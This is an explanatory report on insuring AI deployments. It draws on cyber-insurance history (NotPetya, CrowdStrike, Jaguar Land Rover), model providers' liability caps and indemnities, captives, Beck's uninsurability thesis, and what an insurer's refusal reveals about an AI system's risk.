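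By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover. They took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court, which was due to hear it on 4 January 2024 (Ayers, *Merck, insurers settle case over losses from 2017's NotPetya cyberattack*). The two sides settled before the hearing (Claims Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024), six and a half years after the attack.

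The food company Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and claimed $100 million from Zurich. Its property policy covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", according to a presentation for the European Law Institute (2022). Zurich agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on 1 June 2018 under a similar war exclusion, and withdrew the denial on 18 July. The dispute continued for years until the companies settled on undisclosed terms.

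Insurers call silent cover for cyber losses "silent cyber". Merck and Mondelez had more explicit cover, since their policies named damage to data. The doubt about their cover came from an old exclusion that nobody had revised with cyberattacks in mind. Merck waited six years for an answer, and a small company might have failed in that time. A deployer with affirmative AI cover could face a similar dispute if, for example, its insurer applied an old exclusion for faulty workmanship to an AI agent's mistakes.

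Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion. In August 2022 Lloyd's told the insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that started or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to apply at least to attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. Insurers also had to set out how they and the customer would decide which state was responsible.

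The Lloyd's rule would not have affected Merck's claim, because Merck relied on property policies. It could defeat a similar claim under a cyber policy today, although the insurer and the policyholder might argue about how badly the attack had impaired a state. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber policies now typically exclude losses from war, terrorism and state-sponsored attacks, though some insurers cover hostile acts that fall short of war. Policies are thus clearer partly because insurers have removed cover that a court might have found in the old ones.

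### One supplier's faulty update

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Nobody had attacked CrowdStrike or its customers, and a fix was available within hours. Pain and Romanosky report that most firms recovered quickly but Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million.

Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated soon afterwards that the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Parametrix benefits if companies think their cover is inadequate, but the terms of ordinary cyber policies make a large uninsured loss plausible.

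According to Woods and Wolff, standard cyber policies typically pay only for outages of eight hours or longer. Under such a policy, an online shop that lost $100,000 an hour for seven hours would recover nothing. Companies with longer outages still had to pay their retentions, and the largest losses could exceed policy limits.

Some of Parametrix's own policies pay a fixed sum after an outage of one hour. This is parametric insurance, in which a defined event triggers the payment and the customer does not have to prove a loss. A deployer could use such a policy to cover the first hours of an outage, before its cyber coverage starts. But Parametrix's limits are at most $10 million, which is 2% of Delta's loss.

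Insurers came through the outage easily, since even $1.1 billion would be only about 7% of annual worldwide cyber premiums. They did so partly because their customers bore most of the loss.

### A large company without cover

Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when an attack stopped its production in 2025. The shutdown cost it £50 million a week in lost production, according to Pain and Romanosky. At that rate, a policy with a £100 million limit would have covered two weeks of losses, assuming no retention or waiting period. Insurance would have helped, but only a very large policy would have covered a long shutdown.

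The government's £1.5 billion loan guarantee helped Jaguar Land Rover borrow but did not pay for its losses. The guarantee was also meant to protect suppliers that depended on the carmaker's orders. A cyber policy would have paid Jaguar Land Rover for its own lost income, but suppliers would have needed separate cover for a customer's shutdown. The government might therefore have faced pressure to help even if the carmaker had been fully insured. Similarly, an AI deployer's own policy would do little for suppliers and business customers that lose income when the deployer's system stops working.

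### How much of the loss is insured?

Jaguar Land Rover was unusual for its size. Pain and Romanosky use estimates from the reinsurer Swiss Re for companies in North America and Europe:

| Company's yearly revenue | Share with cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 60–70% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| Below $10 million | 5–10% |

The share of corporate insurance clients choosing cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to a US government report cited by the Atlantic Council. The share among all businesses was probably lower, because these clients already bought other insurance.

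A cyber insurance policy may not pay for the whole loss. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers paid close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized companies in the US, Canada and the UK. This higher figure comes from insurance claims, so it probably leaves out incidents too small to claim for and losses that companies did not itemise, such as lost customers.

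Even at the higher figure, most losses are uninsured when few companies buy cover. If 10% to 20% of companies have policies that pay 70% of their losses, and insured and uninsured companies suffer similar losses, insurance covers 7% to 14% of the total.

Trout and colleagues estimate that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the whole economy. They also estimate total losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, but the two figures cannot both be right. Even 1% of $10 trillion would be $100 billion in claims, over six times the market's yearly premiums. The estimated share is more plausible than the estimated total. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, also concludes that most damage from malicious cyberattacks is uninsured.

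Companies decline cyber insurance for several reasons. In one survey collected by Pain and Romanosky, 36% of small and medium-sized UK companies said the cost was prohibitive. In another, almost half of UK insurance brokers had dealt with a client whose IT department said the company did not need cyber insurance. Misplaced trust in its own controls could similarly lead a deployer to decline AI cover, although some of those IT departments may have been right. Other companies buy cyber insurance only because a contract requires it.

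Doubts about whether cyber insurance will cover losses also matter. Only 35% of small organisations were at least somewhat confident that their policies would do so, compared with 71% of large ones. But the broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 cyber claims and found that 92% of the possible losses customers reported fell within their cover. Some small companies may therefore trust their policies too little. Their doubts could still be justified, because a loss can fall within the cover and exceed the limit.

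### Did insurers make companies safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the market grew but did little to improve security. They expect AI insurance to develop the same way.

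Most cyber insurers reportedly base prices on a company's revenue and industry, so better security does not lower the premium. Security is hard to assess because a company can truthfully report using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) when some old accounts lack it.

A study by Dingchen Ning, summarised by Pain and Romanosky, supports part of this argument. Using data from a large US broker, Ning found that insurers chose customers mainly by their answers to questionnaires, although security scores from outside companies may predict claims better. Small companies' security scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Insurers limited their risk mostly by capping cover, especially for large companies. But Ning found no sign that companies became more careless after buying insurance.

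Insurers could also check a company's answers after an attack and refuse to pay if they were false. FDD (2026) reports that insurers have not used the claims process to enforce the security practices their customers promised, perhaps because they feared losing customers or lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid recording exactly how an attack happened, since people suing the customer might obtain the record. This protects the customer in court but leaves insurers without the data they need to prevent future attacks.

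Other evidence suggests that cyber insurance can improve security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 76% of companies with cyber insurance had invested in their defences to qualify for it or get better terms. However, Sophos sells such defences, and some of these companies might have bought them anyway.

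Woods and Wolff describe a technology-based insurer that intervened more directly. It scanned customers' networks from outside, warned them about openings that ransomware gangs were using, and reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the warnings. Insurers' claims costs also stabilised in 2022, after many had tightened their requirements, but Woods and Wolff note that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the gangs.

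Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism therefore best fits the years before the ransomware surge. Since then, insurers have asked more of their customers, though there is still little evidence of how much this has reduced losses.

### Could AI insurance grow faster?

Trout and colleagues blame cyber insurance's problems largely on competition. Insurers kept their claims data to themselves, used different policy wording and could not agree on minimum security standards. Major insurers did not form a company to share data until 2021. About half of cyber premiums go to reinsurers, which could have refused to support insurers with lax standards. Trout and colleagues think the ransomware losses and the price rises that followed would have been smaller if reinsurers and industry bodies had insisted on multi-factor authentication earlier.

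They argue that if AI insurers coordinate from the start, large companies could assemble several billion dollars of AI cover by 2030. Anaesthesia in the US offers a precedent. Malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims in response to rising premiums in the 1970s and used them to identify safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted those practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment probably contributed too.

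Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require AI companies to report harm and test their systems than wait for insurers to act. Like Trout and colleagues, they expect competing insurers, left alone, to do little to improve safety. Trout and colleagues also want governments to require reports of severe AI incidents. The two groups disagree mainly about whether reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators can get insurers to cooperate.

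The 2030 target of billions of dollars in AI cover would require far faster growth than cyber insurance achieved. In 2013, about 16 years after the first cyber policies, the retailer Target had assembled only $100 million of cover from several insurers when hackers stole its customers' data. Other insurers had turned it away. Around that time, a company could buy at most $300 million to $350 million of cover, and this fell to about $250 million after the breach. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of AI cover already, but few deployers could match that.

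Merck's $1.75 billion of cover was much larger than any of these amounts, and it came from ordinary property policies. Specialist cyber policies of the time could not have replaced it. When insurers exclude AI from a large deployer's ordinary policies, the deployer may likewise lose more cover than it can buy back from specialists.

A deployer can benefit from AI insurance even if its insurer does nothing to make AI safer, because the insurer still pays claims. But if insurers neglect safety while prices are low, their customers may later pay for the resulting losses through higher premiums, as cyber insurance customers did after 2019.

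### Where AI differs

Claims data go out of date even faster for AI than for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues think this could encourage insurers to share data, because claims data kept private soon lose their value. Sharing may also be less risky than it is for cyberattacks, because a report on how often a chatbot invents facts does not help criminals the way a description of a company's weak defences might. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies still have strong reasons to hide their AI failures.

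Deployers also depend on fewer suppliers. Cyber insurers already worry that many of their customers use Windows or the same cloud provider, but Woods and Wolff note that no outage had yet hit all of one provider's data centres. Customers who share a provider but use different data centres can therefore have partly independent risks. Using different data centres doesn't protect deployers from a flaw in a shared AI model, because every copy has the same flaw.

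Finally, many AI losses involve no attacker. Criminals change their methods when companies improve their defences, but an AI model's ordinary mistakes do not adapt to its owner's checks, so past errors could be a better guide to future ones than past cyberattacks are. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this advantage only for narrow tasks that AI has performed for some time, because models otherwise change too quickly.

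The exclusion for state-backed attacks doesn't protect an insurer from one enormous loss if an AI model fails without being attacked. To reduce that risk, the insurer has to exclude or limit cover for model failures, which could remove cover for the ordinary mistakes a deployer most wants to insure.

AI mistakes also lead to claims under many kinds of policy, whereas most cyber cover is now in standalone policies. If the same model gives a patient dangerous advice, leaks a bank's records and misprices an airline's tickets, the claims may go to three departments of an insurer. None of those departments would see how often the model fails unless they combined their records.

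## Who pays for what no policy covers

A deployer's residual exposure is the part of a possible loss that remains after insurance and recoveries from other parties:

residual exposure = loss − insurance payments − recoveries from others.

Only money the deployer actually receives reduces it. A promise from an insolvent insurer leaves it unchanged.

### The parts of residual exposure

| Part | Example for the lender |
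|---|---|
| Retention | The lender pays the first $5 million of a claim |
| Excess over the limit | Borrowers win far more than the policy's $25 million limit |
| Excluded loss | The policy excludes AI, so the insurer pays nothing |
| Disputed claim | The insurer refuses to pay, then settles years later for $15 million |
| Loss that no policy addresses | Borrowers lose trust in the lender and take their next loan elsewhere |
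| Failure to pay | The insurer or the model provider cannot pay what it owes |

These parts can overlap, so adding them up may count the same money twice. For example, if an exclusion applies to the whole claim, the retention and the limit no longer matter.

Disputed claims are the hardest part to estimate in advance. Ropes & Gray note that cover for AI losses can differ even between insurers selling the same type of policy. Legal costs can also add to the exposure, because many professional liability policies count them towards the limit. If the lender's lawyers cost $3 million, a $25 million limit leaves $22 million for the borrowers.

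Residual exposure is different from "residual risk", which usually means the danger that remains after a firm has added safety controls, as it does in the EU's AI Act. If the lender hires staff to check its agent's decisions and halves the yearly chance of the $100 million award, its residual risk falls, but the award would be just as large. Buying a higher insurance limit reduces what the lender itself would have to pay after an award, without making the award less likely.

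### Dividing a $100 million loss

Suppose a court awards 50,000 borrowers $100 million, or $2,000 each, because the lender's agent mishandled their accounts. The lender paid its model provider $1 million in the past year, and their contract caps the provider's liability at that amount. The lender also has an AI policy with a $25 million limit, and $20 million of free assets.

| Who pays | If the policy covers the loss | If the policy excludes the loss |
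|---|---|---|
| Model provider | $1 million | $1 million |
| Insurer | $25 million | $0 |
| Lender | $20 million | $20 million |
| Borrowers or the state | $54 million | $79 million |

The lender's residual exposure is $74 million with cover and $99 million without it. A $5 million retention would not change the table, because the lender would pay it out of the same $20 million and the insurer would still owe its full limit.

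Each borrower receives $920 of the $2,000 if the policy pays and $420 if it does not. The exclusion costs the lender's owners nothing extra because they lose their $20 million either way, which is the judgment-proof problem again. If the lender had $120 million of free assets, the borrowers would receive the full $2,000 in both cases and the exclusion would cost the owners $25 million.

The table leaves out the lender's future profits, which its owners would also lose if it failed.

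Borrowers bear the shortfall unless the state helps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how governments sometimes act as reinsurers of last resort, paying for disasters such as nuclear accidents once private cover runs out. Governments also run funds that compensate people injured by vaccines. Tran doubts that these schemes carry over easily to AI, because public spending is harder to justify for a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good.

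CSIS proposes that the US government prepare a similar backstop for catastrophic AI losses. The backstop would pay only for certified events, and only after the insurance industry had borne a large first share of the losses. The borrowers of one failed lender would probably get nothing, but the same shortfall at hundreds of lenders might qualify.

### What providers' contracts say

The $1 million cap in the example follows the providers' standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's damages and legal costs.

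| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Excluded |
| Promise that the model's answers are accurate | None | None |
| What the cap does not apply to | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
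| When the customer must indemnify the provider | Claims related to the customer's own application, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules |

OpenAI replaced its agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Later that year, CSIS gave the same cap for OpenAI and said other model providers offer comparable terms. Google's Gemini terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also limit its liability to 12 months of payments, or let Google supply the service again instead.

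Such a cap depends on the price of the service, not the harm it might cause. A start-up that pays $200 a month for a coding agent can recover at most $2,400, even if the agent deletes its whole database.

The lender might not recover even its $1 million. It would first have to show that the provider had broken one of the few promises it makes. OpenAI's 2025 agreement guaranteed only that the service would broadly work as its documentation described. Anthropic offers its service "as is" and makes customers responsible for deciding when a person should review the model's answers. The provider could also argue that the borrowers' award was an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether.

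Newer terms deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. They also require customers to set limits for the agents and supervise them.

Anthropic's terms exclude liability for losses that result from suspending its service, for instance when the law prohibits it from supplying a customer. A deployer that lost business in a shutdown like the one in June 2026 could not recover any of that loss from Anthropic under these terms.

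The main exception to the caps is for intellectual property. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers, and pay any damages, if someone claims that the model's output infringes a copyright. CSIS reports that Microsoft offers such an indemnity too, as does Google for its Vertex AI service. These indemnities are valuable because a copyright claim could cost far more than what a customer pays in a year. But they would not help the lender, whose borrowers are suing over fees. CSIS notes that they also exclude deaths, injuries, discrimination, defamation and regulators' fines.

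Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's indemnity covers trademark claims over a customer's use of output in trade, or customers who should have known they were infringing someone's rights. Anthropic also excludes claims over patented inventions that appear in its output, and OpenAI excludes customers who ignored its safety or citation features.

Small differences in an indemnity's wording can determine whether it covers edited output. Suppose a publisher prints a chapter written by a model, an editor rewrites the opening, and a novelist later finds a copied passage near the end. Anthropic's indemnity excludes modified output only to the extent that the claim arises from the changes, so the publisher should keep its protection. Under OpenAI's terms, the indemnity does not apply where the output "was modified". Read literally, that could remove the publisher's protection even though the editor never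 touched the copied passage.

### Can a deployer negotiate better terms?

Small firms have little chance of changing these contracts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Risky Business* (2025), a study of how firms allocate liability for AI in the UK, found that most businesses face standard clauses that move the risk away from large model vendors, as CSIS reports. Small and medium-sized firms in the middle of the supply chain end up with liabilities that neither the developer nor the largest deployers will accept. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that English law lets companies divide risk as they wish, but that they have less freedom in actual negotiations.

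Large firms do somewhat better, but CSIS reports that they too routinely accept terms from model providers that they would refuse from any other supplier. They have only a few providers to choose from, and refusing the terms may mean going without the most advanced AI.

Banks and other financial firms can ask providers to accept more liability. Luke Scanlon, who contributed to a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the case for higher liability rests on the risk that an AI failure is systemic rather than isolated. If the lender negotiated a cap of ten times its yearly fees, the provider would pay up to $10 million and the borrowers' shortfall would fall from $54 million to $45 million.

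The same risk gives the provider a strong reason to refuse higher caps. If every contract caps liability at a year's fees, the provider can never owe all its customers combined much more than a year's revenue, apart from indemnities and other exceptions. If the caps were ten times as high, one faulty update could cost it ten years' revenue.

### What a contract cannot shift

The lender's borrowers never agreed to the provider's cap, so it does not bind them. They could sue the provider directly for the missing $54 million. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the lender would have to reimburse OpenAI, because the claim would concern the lender's application. But the lender would have no money left by then, so OpenAI would bear whatever the court awarded.

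The borrowers would find it difficult to win such a case. They would probably have to prove negligence. In English law, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, this means showing that the provider owed them a duty of care, failed to take enough care and so caused their loss. Courts are often reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving van would have a better chance against the company that built its software.

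In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, concluded that existing English law can generally deal with harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) says the group expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, with negligence and sometimes product liability covering other cases.

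A deployer cannot escape its own duties by blaming the model. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, a professional firm that gives a client substandard advice will probably be liable even if AI made the mistake. But people are not normally liable for harm that was nobody's fault, so if an AI system injures someone even though both the provider and the deployer took reasonable care, the injured person may have no one to claim from. That loss is not part of any firm's residual exposure, because no firm is liable for it.

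English law also limits what a contract can exclude. A business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other negligent harm only where that is reasonable. Kelly wrote in *Business use of AI* (2024) that courts had yet to decide whether clauses excluding liability for defective AI were reasonable. British courts may get few chances to rule on Anthropic's liability cap, because the company's terms for UK customers apply Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin.

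The EU's revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers cannot contract out of liability to people their products injure. But the rules cover harm such as injury and damaged property, so they would not help borrowers who had only lost money. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the UK mostly does not treat AI as a product, so injured people have to prove negligence even though the industry has not yet settled what reasonable care means.

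### Could providers pay?

Making providers liable helps injured people only if the providers can pay. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* advises firms to ask whether an AI supplier can meet its liabilities and has insurance to cover its promises. This matters most for small suppliers that build products on another company's model. If such a supplier has $500,000 and no insurance, its promise to cover $10 million of damages is worth at most $500,000.

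The largest providers have far more money but little insurance. Aon arranged OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million, and Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said insurers do not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit, and CSIS says Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own resources. A leading provider can therefore survive a very large claim without insurance, but it is less clear that it could survive a failure shared by many deployers. If 300 lenders each left their borrowers $54 million short, the total would be $16.2 billion, almost 11 times the settlement. Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements, which would work only while investors were willing to provide it.

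OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives. A captive is an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s.

Suppose a provider puts $500 million into a captive and then faces a $400 million claim. The captive pays the claim, but the provider's group still loses $400 million, as it would have without the captive. CSIS therefore calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". Outsiders share the loss only if the captive has bought reinsurance. With $300 million of reinsurance, the group would lose $100 million plus the cost of the reinsurance.

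A captive can still help claimants by setting aside money that the provider might otherwise have spent, and it can bring tax advantages. But it does nothing for deployers that cannot find cover. If the lender started a captive with $10 million of its own money, it would still have only $20 million in total to pay its borrowers.

Trout proposes that governments require the most advanced AI developers to insure against catastrophes and ban them from using pure captives, which insure only their owner. An outside insurer stands to lose its own money if a developer is careless, so it has a reason to check the developer's safety measures. A captive provides no such outside check. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, that covers a few major developers. Each developer would then pay part of the others' losses and would want them to be careful. But with so few members, the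 mutual might run out of money after one enormous loss.

### Who should bear the loss?

The best argument for leaving losses with deployers is that they choose how to use the model. The lender decided to let its agent charge late fees without review, and it knew how many borrowers a mistake could affect. The provider may not even have known that its model was handling loans. If providers had to pay for losses from every use, they would raise prices for everyone, and a school that used the model to draft timetables would help pay for the lender's risks.

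Providers also say, in effect, through their prices that they are selling a tool and not insurance.

A provider that earns $1 million a year from the lender would lose money if it took on the lender's expected loss of $1 million a year. CSIS adds that providers cannot yet estimate their own liabilities, so they can hardly be expected to take on their customers' liabilities.

The argument for making providers pay is that they control many of the causes. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

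The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it, and that party is not always the provider. Suppose an update makes a model misread payment dates. The provider could catch the fault with one test costing $200,000, whereas 300 lenders testing separately at $50,000 each would spend $15 million, so the provider should bear the loss. If the model reads dates correctly but a lender gave its agent the wrong grace period, only that lender could easily have prevented the error, so the lender should pay.

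Many failures will have both kinds of cause. The update may have introduced the fault in January, while a monthly check of late fees would have revealed it in February. If the lender made no checks until December, the provider could fairly bear the first month's losses and the lender most of the rest. A cap of one year's fees leaves the lender with nearly all of the loss, whether or not the lender caused it.

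Dividing losses by cause would require detailed logs, which many deployers may lack, and the provider would have to disclose what it had changed. Lawyers and experts could cost more than a small claim is worth, so for such claims it may be better to make one party pay by default and let it recover from the other when the evidence is clear. The deployer is the natural choice because customers know whom they dealt with, but this works only if the provider's contract does not block the deployer from claiming against the provider.

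## What an insurer's refusal means for a deployer

If a deployer cannot find an insurer, that does not by itself show that its AI system is too dangerous to use. Insurers have a reason to look for danger, because they lose money when they underestimate it, but they also turn down fairly safe uses of AI and sometimes cover dangerous ones.

### From refusal to danger

The argument against deploying an AI system that nobody will insure has three premises:

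1. Insurers will cover a use of AI if the deployer can pay more than the cover costs them.
2. If the use does more good than harm, the deployer can pay that much.
3. A firm should not deploy an AI system that does more harm than good.

Suppose the lender's agent saves it $3 million a year and has an expected loss of $1 million. Full cover would cost $1.5 million, so both the lender and an insurer would gain from a deal. According to this argument, if every insurer refuses to cover the agent even for a $3 million premium, they must think the agent is far more dangerous than the lender does.

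The second premise is the weakest, because the price of cover includes more than expected harm. In the earlier example of 300 firms that share a model, the capital needed for a shared failure raised the price to $850,000 a year for an expected loss of $50,000. A firm that gained $500,000 a year from the model could not pay that, even though its gain would be ten times the expected harm.

Somebody bears the risk of a $3 billion failure whether or not anyone insures it, but the insurer's price overstates what that risk costs society, because a loss that size is enormous for a single insurer and small for a national economy.

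### Beck's boundary and its critics

In the best-known version of the argument, the sociologist Ulrich Beck treated the limit of private insurance as the boundary between risks a society can control and dangers it can't. He called the gravest modern threats "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects" in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*. The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on critics of a technology. If a company's engineers call a plant safe and no insurer will cover it, the doubt comes from other businesses with money at stake.

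*Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) describes three features of such threats. Their causes and effects are not confined to one place, nobody can calculate their consequences, and money cannot make up for them. A fault in a widely used AI model fits the first two fairly well. The third does not apply if the fault makes a lender wrongly charge a late fee, because the lender can refund it with interest.

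The US anti-nuclear group NIRS has used the same reasoning against nuclear power, pointing out under the heading "Non-insurable at any cost" that insurers refused to cover the industry fully. But they did cover it up to a limit, and a limit shows how much insurers can afford to lose rather than how likely they think an accident is.

*Against Beck* (2006) argues that Beck did not understand some basics of the insurance industry. According to Sørensen's *Ulrich Beck* (2018), Beck's theory centres on risks that nobody can calculate or insure, so it matters whether insurers cover risks they cannot calculate.

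Terrorism is the main test case for Beck's claims about catastrophes. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that insurers compensated the losses of 11 September 2001 reasonably well, then worked with the government to keep terrorism cover available in many settings. They concluded that this contradicted much of what Beck had said.

An insurer's refusal can end quickly. *Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) reports that New Orleans airport had been paying $321,000 a year for $300 million of cover against nearly all risks, including terrorism. After 20 September it could get only a policy that excluded terrorism. Soon afterwards, one insurer offered $50 million of terrorism cover for $450,000, and another offered the same amount for just over $300,000. By late October the airport had an offer of a further $100 million for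 $573,000. The price per million dollars of cover had fallen from $9,000 to less than $6,000 within weeks, without any federal support.

Other buyers may have found cover much more expensive. *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2005) reports a quote of $6.9 million for $150 million of cover, about eight times the airport's last price per million. That property may have been a more likely target, or the insurer may have been more frightened.

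These cases only partly refute Beck. Insurers offered the airport only half its former cover, and in 2002 Congress set up a federal programme to share terrorism losses. Beck had also expected businesses, insurers and states to negotiate over who would pay. But the airport was no safer in late October than a month earlier, so the first refusal was poor evidence of how dangerous the airport was to run. Ericson and Doyle likewise found that insurers' perceptions can create shortages of cover.

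Insurers may also gain by calling a risk uninsurable. Bougen describes an industry representative whose written evidence to Congress in October 2001 called terrorism impossible to quantify and therefore uninsurable. When he spoke, the representative said it was unquantifiable only "at this stage". In 2005 another representative told Congress that terrorism was uninsurable in both practice and theory, while asking it to extend federal support for a line of business that Bougen describes as lucrative. AI insurers would have a similar reason to exaggerate if governments were considering a backstop for AI losses.

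### Does a refusal amount to a ban?

CSIS claims that for many and perhaps most businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". It treats a refusal as an obstacle that governments should remove, whereas Beck treats it as a warning to heed.

Its best example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

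The insurance mattered because the ports required it. No one has to prove they are insured before switching on an AI agent, and firms often operate without cover. Jaguar Land Rover made cars without cyber insurance, and most small companies don't have it either. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI models even though they face claims far larger than their insurance. The rapid growth of business spending on AI is weaker evidence against CSIS's argument, because many deployers probably believed their older policies covered them.

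CSIS's claim is more convincing where a bank or a customer requires insurance. Trout and colleagues report that major construction projects stopped after the 2001 attacks because developers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans. A deployer should therefore check its loan agreements and customer contracts before its policies come up for renewal. If a lender deploys an AI agent and its own bank requires professional liability insurance without an AI exclusion, losing that cover could put the lender in default, however safe the agent is.

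### What a deployer should conclude

A refusal is strong evidence of danger only if insurers would have accepted a safe system. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI agent is dangerous, and insurers refuse 90% of dangerous agents. If they refuse only 10% of safe ones, a refusal raises that chance to 50%. If they refuse 60% of safe ones, it raises the chance to only about 14%. If an insurer excludes AI from every policy without examining anyone's system, its refusal is no evidence that this agent is dangerous.

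The deployer can often learn more by asking its broker to seek quotes on different terms.

| Why insurers refuse | How the deployer might tell | What to conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expected harm | They still refuse after seeing thorough tests | This use may be too dangerous | Reduce the use or cap transaction sizes. If the harm still outweighs the benefit, do not deploy |
| Correlation | They offer cover that excludes the model provider's failures | The firm may be careful but shares a danger with others | Add a second provider and hold reserves |
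| Missing data | Their quotes differ widely, or their limits are very low | Nobody knows the risk well, including the deployer | Start with small transactions, record the results and hold reserves |
| Hidden information | They ask for tests or logs that the firm has not supplied | They may suspect the firm is careless | Supply the evidence |
| A passing market cycle | They refuse firms like this one that they covered last year | The refusal reveals little about this use | Hold reserves and ask again later |

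Capping the number of accounts an agent may handle before a person reviews its work can do more than insurance to protect borrowers. The lender's possible $100 million award came from 50,000 borrowers who were owed $2,000 each. If the cap is 5,000 accounts and the review catches the fault, the largest award falls to $10 million. The lender could pay that from its $20 million of assets, so its borrowers would be fully protected even if no insurer offered a policy.

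The cap could also determine whether the lender should deploy the agent. If the agent saves $600,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of failure, the expected yearly loss without the cap is $1 million, so the agent is not worth using with or without insurance. The cap reduces that expected loss to $100,000, which makes the agent worth using.

Reserves suit smaller losses. If the lender put aside $1 million a year, it would need 80 years to save the $80 million its borrowers would otherwise go without. A second provider protects the lender from an outage, but it protects against wrong answers only if the lender compares the two models' answers. The lender could send one in every hundred late-fee decisions to both models and have a person review any disagreement.

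CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental obstacle, and it is the one a deployer can do most about. Munich Re, for example, did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to check deployers' systems, so that a firm could show several insurers one trusted report instead of undergoing a separate inspection for each.

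Market cycles have little to do with any one deployer. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers raise prices and tighten their terms when capital is short, recent losses are high or reinsurance becomes expensive. A bad hurricane season could therefore make AI cover harder to find.

An insurer may have several reasons for a refusal. It might refuse to cover a start-up with an untested agent, built on the same model as everyone else's, for three reasons, and good test results would remove only one or two of them.

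### A small policy proves little

An insurer's acceptance can also mislead a deployer. Suppose one agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $25 million loss, and another has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Under a policy with a $25 million limit and no retention, the insurer expects to pay $250,000 a year for either agent. It can therefore offer both deployers the same price, even though the second agent's expected loss is 400 times as large.

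The insurer may also have excluded the worst losses, or never thought about them. According to Bougen, insurers faced claims of about $40 billion after the September 2001 attacks because they had provided terrorism cover without pricing it.

An insurer's decision to cover an AI system is better evidence of safety if the insurer has tested the system, the coverage limit is close to the largest plausible loss, and the insurer keeps much of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

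### Losses too large for private insurers

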